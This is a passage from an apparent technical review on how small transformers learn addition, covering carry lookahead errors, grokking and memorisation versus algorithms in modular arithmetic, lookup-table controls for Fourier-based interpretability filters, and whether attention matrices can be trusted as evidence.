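
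The same doubt would apply to the contest models. In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (ks2048, 2026), a forum thread about AdderBoard, one commenter asks whether accuracy on 11-digit numbers would fall gradually or collapse. If a model got 12,345,678,900 + 1 wrong, limited lookahead couldn't be the cause, because that sum needs no carrying. The model might never have learned to line up an eleventh column.

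The contests cover numbers of up to ten digits, and a model that adds all of those correctly has learned the intended algorithm for that task, even if it fails on eleven-digit numbers. melephant says that the four-digit adder doesn't support other widths. A fairer test for models like these is to train the same design on longer numbers and see whether its errors increase. A fixed lookahead of two would fail on 1.35% of five-digit sums, 3.6% of ten-digit sums and 5.7% of fifteen-digit sums.

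### Reading the wrong answers

Errors from a fixed lookahead are recognisable because each missed carry makes the answer too low by exactly one power of ten, even when several digits are wrong. If the adder writes 9s where there should be 0s, the 9s almost cancel the missing 1 further left. In the earlier example of 445 + 555, a lookahead of one gives 900, which is too low by 100, and a lookahead of two gives 0, which is too low by 1,000.

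The size of the shortfall also shows the lookahead. If the carry starts in the units and the answer is 1,000 too low, the adder handled the tens and hundreds digits correctly but missed the carry into the thousands, so its lookahead is two. An adder with a lookahead of three would make about 31 mistakes in the contest's random sums. Someone who subtracted each wrong answer from the right one would see the pattern within minutes. AdderBoard's checking program reports only the accuracy, whether the entry passed and how long it took, so the pattern is lost unless someone saves the answers.

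Quirke and Barez use errors in a similar way to show that each row of their adder calculates one digit. After removing the attention heads' output from a row, they counted how often each combination of digits was wrong. For one row, 97 answers were wrong only in the ten-thousands digit, and the next most common combination occurred seven times. Accuracy alone would have shown that the row mattered, but not which digit it calculated.

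Examining errors helps only if the test produces some. An adder with a lookahead of six would probably make no errors on 10,000 random sums, so the tester also needs sums with long carry chains. Errors with no common pattern are harder to interpret, though the lack of a pattern is some evidence against a fixed lookahead.

If a model writes out its working, a reader can look for the step that went wrong. Kasliwal's model got only 11.2% of multiplications right, and one of its failures was 983 × 43. It split the problem into six smaller products and got all six right, but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The answer is 1,723 too high, so a single missed carry can't be the cause. Kasliwal blames the format, which made the model add all the products in one step, and suggests having it add them two at a time.

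## Whether a lookup table can be told from an algorithm

A model's wrong answers can show which rule it follows, but a correct answer looks the same whether the model stored it or calculated it. Modular addition is a good task for comparing memorisation and calculation, because a network often memorises its training problems first and learns to calculate later in the same run.

### Success long after memorisation

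Power and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, division and other operations modulo 97. (Modulo 97, a ÷ b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b.) Each number is a single token, so the input contains no digits and the network has to learn from examples how the numbers relate. In the best-known run in *Grokking*, the network trained on half of the division problems and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

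Not every task produces this late jump. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table to train on. When the jump does happen, its timing depends heavily on the amount of data. In one task, when the networks had 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time before the jump by 40–50%.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned by the end of training. They trained it on 3,830 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon got all the training sums right, and its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

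The network represents each number as an angle. A full turn stands for the modulus p, so adding angles automatically gives the remainder. The size of each unit depends on a whole number k, the frequency, and a number a becomes the angle $\varphi_a = 2\pi ka/p$. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them with two standard identities:

$$\cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \cos\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b - \sin\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$

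$$\sin(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \sin\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b + \cos\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$

It then scores every possible answer c:

$$\cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b-\varphi_c) = \cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b)\cos\varphi_c + \sin(\varphi_a+\varphi_b)\sin\varphi_c$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives −0.809 and the second gives 0.588, which are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. At frequency 2, each unit is 144°. The scores are:

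| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second widens the gap between its score and that of the closest wrong answer. This matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, whichever single frequency the network used, some wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

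A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The network's held-out loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A single wrong answer would have added over 300 times that much to the average, so the network must get every sum right. (Other networks trained on this task combine the angles differently, and researchers call the two methods the Clock and the Pizza.)

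### Signs of the algorithm before the score rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites the network's scores over the whole table of a and b as a sum of waves. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the constant term and the waves that depend on a + b at the five frequencies. This measures how well the network would do with the trigonometric method alone. They calculated the excluded loss by removing only the five frequencies and testing the network on its training problems. They reasoned that memorised answers would be spread thinly over all the waves, so removing a few would do little harm unless the network was calculating its answers.

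| Passes through the data | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle stage lasts 8,000 passes. The usual scores hardly move, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network relies more and more on the five frequencies, even for problems it has already memorised. The sudden jump in the score comes afterwards, when the network loses its memorised answers.

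These measures can't serve as an early warning on a new task. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the trained network to learn which frequencies to look for, and they say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

### Why memorisation comes first

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that each do a particular job. One memorises and the other calculates. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights:

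$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the training problems} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. The memorising circuit develops faster and soon fits the training set. But if the calculating circuit is more efficient, training can keep reducing the total loss by strengthening the calculating circuit and weakening the memorising one.

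The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. The memorising circuit needs more weight for every new problem, but the calculating circuit does not. Below some critical number of problems, memorising is more efficient, so training does not favour a switch to calculating.

Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict a previously unreported effect: a network that had learned to add modulo 113 would lose accuracy on the rest of the table if it was trained further on only a small part. When they tested this, accuracy on the rest fell to almost zero. As the theory predicts, this happened at the same amount of data for different strengths of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 problems, just above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling held-out accuracy, including one at 83%. A partial score can therefore come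 from a mixture of stored and calculated answers.

They also reproduced grokking without any calculation. Their simulation had two lookup tables, one with the right answers to every problem and one that was right only on the training problems. Training adjusted only the weight given to each table. When the complete table was more efficient but slower to gain strength, the held-out loss fell late, as it does in a real network. So a late improvement on held-out problems doesn't by itself show that a network has learned to calculate.

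The theory doesn't explain why calculating circuits develop more slowly. It also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues didn't use weight decay in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that training itself also favours small weights to some extent.

Later studies measured how much the amount of data and the weight decay affect when a network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks without attention in 384 configurations. Doubling the data cut the time to generalisation by a factor of about four, and doubling the weight decay cut it by a factor of about 1.6. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a stronger effect of weight decay across 293 runs, where the delay between memorisation and generalisation was inversely proportional to weight decay. The two results aren't directly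 comparable, because Kataria's times also include the training before memorisation.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the overall size of the weights. Without this control, their networks generalised when the weights had shrunk to a particular size. Holding the weights above that size delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it. Still, weight size can't be the whole explanation, because in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a network trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights generalised while the usual measure of their size, based on squares, went up.

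Memorisation doesn't always come first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the training set, because memorising would have taken them longer. Larger networks memorise faster, and the delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. It typically started at a size about 32% below the one this comparison predicted.

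Learning the rule and memorising examples can also overlap. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained transformers to fill in a table of scores for aligning two short strings of DNA letters. To each training answer they added four random bits, which the network could only memorise. When held-out accuracy began to rise, training accuracy on the tables was roughly the held-out accuracy plus the accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the network was doing both at once.

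So and colleagues also found that more data doesn't always help. On the alignment task, networks learned in the fewest steps with an intermediate amount of data, while on three-digit multiplication extra data helped at first and then made little difference. Their experiments with simpler rules suggest one reason is that small datasets contain chance patterns that help the network start learning the rule, and these patterns fade as the dataset grows.

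### A lookup table that passes the filter

The restricted loss depends on a filter, and a similar filter can make a pure lookup table look as if it can add. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) demonstrated this with the task that Nanda and colleagues used. The table stores the answers to 3,830 training sums modulo 113. For a stored sum, it gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. For the other 8,939 sums, it gives every answer 0.

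They tried five random choices of training sums:

| Choice of training sums | Held-out sums right, unfiltered | Held-out sums right, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 (0.88%) | 8,939 (100%) |
| 2 | 68 (0.76%) | 8,939 (100%) |
| 3 | 79 (0.88%) | 8,939 (100%) |
| 4 | 81 (0.91%) | 8,939 (100%) |
| 5 | 77 (0.86%) | 8,939 (100%) |

The few correct answers without the filter are accidental, because the program picks 0 when all the scores are equal, and 0 is right about once in 113 times. A table that also recognised swapped pairs would get about 30% right. With the filter, the table gets everything right.

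The filter keeps every wave that depends only on a + b, and the leak follows from a short calculation. A general wave has one frequency for each number:

$$\omega^{ka+lb}, \qquad \text{where } \omega = e^{2\pi i/p}$$

Adding t to a and subtracting t from b leaves the sum unchanged but multiplies the wave by $\omega^{(k-l)t}$. Averaging over all p values of t multiplies it by

$$\frac{1+\omega^{k-l}+\omega^{2(k-l)}+\cdots+\omega^{(p-1)(k-l)}}{p}$$

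This factor is 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise, so the averaging keeps exactly the waves that the filter keeps. The filter therefore replaces the scores for each sum with the average over all p pairs that have the same answer.

For example, the pairs with answer 2 modulo 5 are (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Suppose the table has stored only (1, 1) and (4, 3). It gives answer 2 a score of 1 for each of those pairs, and gives every answer 0 for the other three. Averaged over all five pairs, answer 2 scores 0.4 and every other answer scores 0. The filter assigns these average scores to all five pairs, so the table now gets (3, 4) right, although it never stored that pair.

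Modulo 113, the training set contains about 34 pairs for each answer, and the filtered table needs only one of them. The chance that a random training set of this size has no pair for at least one answer is less than 3 in 10¹⁶. The method doesn't need the answers to be sums. When Janati and colleagues gave each group of pairs a random new answer, the filtered table still got every relabelled answer right.

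The same thing can happen with a real network. At step 3,000 of one training run, a transformer got only 0.30% of held-out sums right, but 95.14% of all sums after filtering. As the lookup table shows, the filtered score can't support the conclusion that the network had already learned to add and that something was masking its ability.

### Which evidence survives the control

A lookup table has a harder time getting a low restricted loss, because that loss keeps only five of the 56 frequencies. With five frequencies, the table got 24–29% of held-out sums right when Janati and colleagues chose the lowest ones, and 64–87% when they chose the strongest. In theory all the frequencies are equally strong in this table, so rounding errors decided which ones ranked strongest. The table's loss would be less impressive than those accuracies. If it gave stored answers a score of 30, its loss with five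 frequencies would still be around 4, compared with 4.7 for guessing.

A specially designed table can do better. Janati and colleagues scaled each stored answer according to how many training sums shared it. With that change, a single frequency was enough for 100% accuracy in all 280 combinations of frequency and training set they checked. Nobody has suggested that training produces such a table, but its accuracy shows that good performance on a few frequencies doesn't prove that a network is calculating.

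The excluded loss is better at telling a lookup table from an algorithm. When Janati and colleagues removed all the waves that depend on a + b, apart from the constant term, the lookup table still got every training example right, and its accuracy over all input pairs was 30%, exactly its training share. Trained networks that had solved the task fell to about 1.5% or less, so they had lost their training answers too. A rise in the excluded loss is therefore good evidence that a network has stopped relying on stored answers, and it remains the best support for the gradual change that Nanda and colleagues describe.

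Some other popular tests don't distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm. Moving the waves to different frequencies cut filtered accuracy to 2.64% in one trained network and to 3.07% in the lookup table. The number of frequencies isn't a reliable sign either, because it depends on the method used to update the weights. Networks trained with the usual method, AdamW, concentrated on about five frequencies, while those trained with a newer one, Muon, spread over 326 pairs of waves, counted over the whole table of a and b.

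Janati and colleagues also used two tests that a plain lookup table fails. One averages scores only over other held-out sums with the same answer. The table has nothing stored for those sums, so all its scores are zero, but five networks that had learned the task got 98–100% right. The test still groups sums by their correct answers, so it shows that the networks' scores on unseen sums contain useful information, but not what method produced them.

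The other test, which doesn't use grouping, fits a new output layer to the network's internal vectors using only the training sums, then tries it on held-out sums. The new layer got at most 1.12% right when the network had only memorised and at least 99.40% once the network had generalised. The test can also reveal knowledge that the ordinary score misses. In five networks whose accuracy had later collapsed, the new layer still got at least 98.20% right.

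The filter leaks information about the answers because its design relies on which problems share an answer, even though it isn't given the answers themselves. Other inspection tools could leak in the same way if they group problems by the correct result or by a carry. Running the tool on a lookup table of the training set is a quick check for this. If the table gives a positive result, a positive result from the network is weak evidence that it learned an algorithm.

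### A table of 60 cases

The tables above hold answers to whole problems. The one-layer adder that Quirke and Barez studied may contain a much smaller table, as part of a method for adding. They suggest that its feed-forward layer combines three pieces of information from the attention heads:

- whether the column two places down produces a carry (2 possibilities)
- whether the next column down produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither (3 possibilities)
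- the last digit of the column's own sum (10 possibilities)

That makes 60 combinations, and the layer would store the digit to write for each. Quirke and Barez haven't tested this, but they say the layer is large enough to hold them all.

If the table exists, it can't be completely right, because its lookahead is only two columns. Ten of its entries have no single correct digit because they cover cases where the next column sums to 9 and the one below it doesn't produce a carry by itself. The table would also be larger than necessary, since 20 entries would be enough given the true incoming carry.

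People also use a table when they add on paper, because they remember that 7 + 8 is 15 rather than counting it out. There are 100 such facts, or 55 if order doesn't matter, and relying on them doesn't mean that someone can't add. Even the trigonometric network starts by looking up stored sines and cosines for each of 113 numbers. So finding a table in a network isn't enough to tell whether it has learned an algorithm.

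### Three ways to draw the line

One criterion compares the size of the table with the number of possible problems. A table of sixty entries can't list the answers to 10 billion sums. The comparison is less helpful for modular addition. Song and Ye found that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, with about 226,000 parameters, could hold the whole addition table twice over, so its size doesn't rule out memorisation. Smaller networks are more informative. By the same estimate, storing half of the division table modulo 113 takes about 55,000 parameters, and Song and Ye found slightly smaller networks that solved nearly the whole table.

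Another criterion, the one that matters to users, is whether the network gets every input right, as the intended algorithm does. With only 12,769 sums, a researcher can check them all, but a complete lookup table would also pass. Ten-digit addition has too many problems to check in full.

The last criterion is whether the network reuses its parts. In column addition, knowing that 7 + 8 = 15 helps with billions of problems, whereas an entry in a list of whole answers helps with only one. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) looked for reuse in a two-layer transformer that added modulo 59. Some problems gave the numbers directly, and others gave one or both as letters with values assigned earlier in the row, such as "b = 17". The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form.

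The network learned to add plain numbers first and to look up letters later. Once it had learned both, it used the same part to add in either case. For the same two numbers, the internal vectors just before the last feed-forward layer were nearly identical whether the numbers came from letters or not. Exoo and colleagues then isolated the adding part and ran it on every pair of numbers, and it got all but two of the 3,481 right (99.94%).

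Reuse alone wouldn't have ruled out memorisation, because the shared part could have been a table of sums. The withheld pairs make that implausible, since a table of the training pairs would lack about 1,000 of the sums the part was tested on. The detailed analysis covers one training run, although a second run showed similar stages of learning.

The criteria disagree about some of the cases:

| Method | Stored entries and possible problems | Right on every problem | Reuses its parts |
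|---|---|---|---|
| Table of training sums modulo 113 | 3,830 for 12,769 | no | no |
| Table of all sums modulo 113 | 12,769 for 12,769 | yes | no |
| One-layer adder, if it has the 60-entry table | 60 for 10 billion | no | yes |
| Column addition with a table of digit sums | 100 for 10 billion | yes | yes |
| Trigonometric network modulo 113 | 113 for 12,769 | yes | yes |

Judged by size and reuse, the one-layer adder has an algorithm, but the algorithm is wrong and fails on about 1% of sums. Those two criteria are useful for ruling out memorisation but often miss shortcuts. Checking behaviour on all inputs catches every shortcut, but it can't distinguish a complete table from a calculation. That distinction may not matter to the user when the task is small and finite. In ten-digit addition, however, no test can cover every problem, so confidence in the untested sums has to come from knowing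 which parts the network reuses and whether they carry all the information the answer depends on.

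## Whether the attention matrix can be trusted as evidence

Quirke and Barez inferred their one-layer adder's lookahead from its attention matrix, and the adder then failed about as often as expected for a lookahead of two. The main critics of this kind of inference studied other tasks, where they found models that perform equally well with very different attention matrices, and models whose tidy matrices have little to do with the task.

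### Matching brackets with almost any attention pattern

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on strings of brackets. The most recently opened bracket must close first, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. A programmer would normally solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it is closed. The top bracket then determines which closing bracket can come next. A transformer could do the same by attending to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this.

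The models had two layers with one head each and trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All of them got at least 97% of closing brackets right, but most didn't have the tidy attention pattern. To measure how much the patterns varied, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starts and compared their attention matrices on the same string, adding up the squared differences between entries. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for matrices filled at random. Models trained in the same way therefore differed almost as much as random matrices do.

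Equal attention to every token also works, with over 99% accuracy, because the values of matched brackets can cancel. Suppose the value for an opening square bracket is the vector u, the value for an opening round bracket inside it is v, and the value for the closing round bracket is −v. For the string "[()", the head's output is proportional to u + v − v = u. This leaves only the unmatched bracket, and the feed-forward layer can produce the closing bracket that matches it. The attention weights would be the same for any other string of that length.

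Tidy attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. But copying requires only the current token, which reaches the output without attention, so the pattern didn't show how the model did the task.

However, looking inside the bracket models revealed a weakness that did not show up in the ordinary test. Many did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. For models with a simplified first layer, Wen and colleagues combined attention weights with values to calculate how far matched pairs were from cancelling out. The models with the largest imbalance tended to do worst on long strings. Penalising changes in a model's predictions when extra matched pairs were added at the start reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy.

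### The 2019 exchange over attention as explanation

The dispute began with text classifiers. In these models, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and a single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One model classed a film review as negative and put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across a large set of film reviews, the ranking of words by attention correlated only weakly with their ranking by how sensitive the prediction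 was to each word (about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights aren't independent of the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights after training, separately for each text, so they hadn't produced a model that would compute those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

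On one news task, fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention was barely needed there, so shuffling it could prove little. On film reviews, a complete model was trained to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently. Its attention was substantially different, yet it scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

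Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Even so, they accepted that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

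Later work didn't fully resolve the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question-answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that researchers can't tell whether different weights are a legitimate alternative explanation or a misleading one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset. Arithmetic largely avoids this problem because researchers can list the digits that an answer depends on.

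One of Jain and Wallace's own results supports reading attention as evidence in simple models. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one question-answering task. They suggest that the recurrent network mixes words before the attention layer, so a large weight at "waste" may also reflect other words. A one-layer transformer is more like the simpler model, because its heads receive tokens that no earlier layer has mixed.

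### Two correct methods for modular addition

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a one-layer transformer can add modulo 59 perfectly with or without learned attention. Both the ordinary transformer and the one with constant attention weights place the numbers around circles, but they add them differently. The ordinary transformer uses the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues had described. The constant-attention model uses a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

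The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. If their angles are $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\varphi_a-\varphi_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\varphi_a+\varphi_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\varphi_a+\varphi_b}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the answer, or the exact opposite direction. The feed-forward layer can double the angle approximately using absolute values, which also removes the ambiguity. The score for a possible answer c is then

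$$\left|\cos\frac{\varphi_a-\varphi_b}{2}\right|\cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b-\varphi_c)$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle. Using several circles helps because the first factor can be small on one circle and larger on another. Modulo 5, it is 0.81 at frequency 1 and 0.31 at frequency 2 for 3 + 4, and these values are swapped for 1 + 3. In both cases the right answer scores 1.12 in total and no wrong answer scores above zero.

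To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues examined how the scores varied with the inputs. In the constant-attention model, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza method. When they kept only three circles, the constant-attention model got 91.4% of sums right, while the ordinary transformer still got 100%.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes models trained with various mixtures of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention increased, models switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider models switched at a higher share. About two-thirds of the one-layer models didn't arrange the numbers in clear circles.

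These results show that attention weights alone don't identify a model's method. But they don't show that a model can answer without the information it needs, because constant attention still brings both numbers to the position where the model answers.

### Heads that do several jobs

In larger models, a head may do much more than a narrow test suggests. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for examining heads across a wide range of text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help work out the width of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also connects the parts of long words and years. For example, the model splits 1776 into the tokens 1 and 776, and the head attends from the second to the first. When the researchers varied the year, the head did this strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit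 that their earlier analysis hadn't revealed.

Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", which a reader could not tell from the tokens alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

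Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour overall. But not every head performs several separate functions. They also studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, and their best guess is that this selection is one case of a single, more general behaviour.

The problem is smaller for an adder, because it only does addition. But researchers could make a similar mistake if they examine only common sums, because a head may behave differently on a long carry chain.

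### What a near-zero weight rules out

None of these critics found a one-layer transformer whose answer depended on a distant token that every head ignored. The formula for attention explains why such a case would be surprising. In a one-layer model, the vector at position $i$ after attention is

$$x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, f_h(x_j)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, and $f_h(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The feed-forward layer and the final scores at position $i$ depend only on the vector computed there. When $j \neq i$, token $j$'s content can enter that vector only through the terms multiplied by $A^h_{ij}$. If those weights are close to zero in every head, changing the token barely changes the vector.

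A gap in the attention matrix, like the missing units digits in the one-layer adder, can rule out an algorithm whatever the feed-forward layer does. A large weight is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the model uses the digit, or whether it uses it at all.

How much a token contributes also depends on the size of the vector that its attention weight multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied the language model BERT, whose heads often put large weights on tokens that only separate passages. They found that the vectors for these tokens tended to be small, so the tokens contributed little. They recommend measuring the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight.

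The same effect can make a weight important even when its entry looks blank on a plot. In the BERT head with the most variation, vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A weight of 0.05 on the longest vector would contribute 0.63, more than the 0.48 from a weight of 0.5 on the shortest. Later layers can also amplify a small difference, so the argument is exact only when the weights are zero.

The softmax creates another complication, because all the weights in a row must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of $\varepsilon$ when its digit is 4 and $\varepsilon'$ when its digit is 9. The change multiplies every other weight in the row by

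$$\frac{1-\varepsilon'}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If both weights are tiny, this factor is almost 1. But if the weight is 0.01 for a 4 and 0.60 for a 9, the other weights shrink to about 40% of their former size. A matrix recorded only on sums with a 4 in that place would make the digit look irrelevant. To rule out a digit, a researcher has to check that its weight stays small for all ten values. This competition can also make a head follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Luger and colleagues say that their method can't detect such rules because it examines one pair of tokens at a time.

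With more layers, information can take indirect routes. If a second-layer head at the answer position puts a weight of 0.9 on an intermediate position, and a first-layer head there puts 0.8 on the units digit, the combined weight is 0.72, even if the answer position never attends to the units digit directly. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. An earlier head can also change where a later one attends, as in the Zambia example, and multiplying the weights along each route doesn't capture that effect. In a deeper model, we can therefore safely rule out a digit only if it has no route at all to the position where the model answers.

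### The same attention in two digit orders

A one-layer model can also use answer digits it has already written, and how much they help depends on the order of the digits. Suppose an adder writes each digit by attending only to that digit's column and the next one down. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two digits in the lower column, and $s$ that column's answer digit.

If the model writes the lowest digit first, it has already written $s$. A carry leaves the lower column exactly when

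$$a+b>s$$

If no carry leaves the column, $s$ equals $a+b$, or $a+b+1$ if a carry came in, so it is never smaller than $a+b$. If a carry does leave, $s$ is 10 less than one of those totals, so it is always smaller than $a+b$. Provided that $s$ is correct, the model can therefore detect an outgoing carry by comparing $s$ with $a+b$, without knowing where the carry started.

If the model writes the highest digit first, it hasn't written $s$ yet. The most recent digit comes from the column above instead. The difference appears when the model writes the thousands digit in these two sums:

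| Sum | Order | Own column | Next column down | Digit just written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00445 + 00555 | lowest first | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 00444 + 00555 | lowest first | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 00445 + 00555 | highest first | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 00444 + 00555 | highest first | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |

With the lowest digit first, the digit just written distinguishes the two sums. Since 4 + 5 is greater than 0, the first sum has a carry, and since 4 + 5 isn't greater than 9, the second doesn't. With the highest digit first, the model has the same information in both cases but needs to give different answers. (It has also written a leading zero, but that is the same in both sums.)

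Attention to the problem's digits is identical in the two orders. But one adder has enough information to get every sum right, while the other looks just one digit ahead and would get only about 65% of random ten-digit sums right. The matrix needn't show this difference, because an adder can use the digit it has just written without any attention.

This still doesn't prove that a lowest-first adder uses the digit, but a researcher can check by replacing it. If the model uses the digit in the first sum, changing the answer's hundreds digit from 0 to 9 before the model continues should make it write 0 instead of 1 as the thousands digit. If it still writes 1, it is probably working out the carry from the problem's digits. The same test could show which method MicroAdder uses for carries, since its write-up describes both.

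### Testing a reading by intervention

An attention matrix records where each head attended. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers moved from visualising attention to changing heads directly to find out what causes an answer. The simplest such method is ablation, which removes a head's output or replaces it with an average. Ablation helped show what individual heads do in several adders.

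The result of ablating an attention head depends on whether the other heads can adjust. Wen and colleagues compare two 2019 studies of language models that seem to disagree. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled individual heads and found that the most important ones usually weren't easy to interpret. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while the rest of the model kept training, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable roles. Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Letting the other heads adapt may be a fairer test, but the surviving heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

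Activation patching gives a more specific test. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head at the equals sign carries the information that the units column produces a carry. The test runs as follows, for a model that writes the highest digit first:

1. Run the model on 445 + 555 and save the head's output at the equals sign.

2. Run the model on 444 + 555, replacing the same head's output with the saved one. If the reading is right, the first answer digit should change from 0 to 1.

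3. Repeat the experiment in the other direction. The first digit of 445 + 555 should change from 1 to 0.

4. As a control, copy the output from 446 + 555 into 445 + 555. The units produce a carry in both sums, so the first digit should stay at 1.

Ablation often shows only that the model gets worse, whereas patching tests for a particular new answer. The control matters because the head might transmit the exact units digits rather than only whether there is a carry.

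Researchers can also separate where a head attends from what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. If an adder's attention depends only on the digits' positions, reusing the weights from one sum in another should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the digits' values affect where the model attends, and a matrix from a single sum could be misleading.

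### When a carry is present but unused

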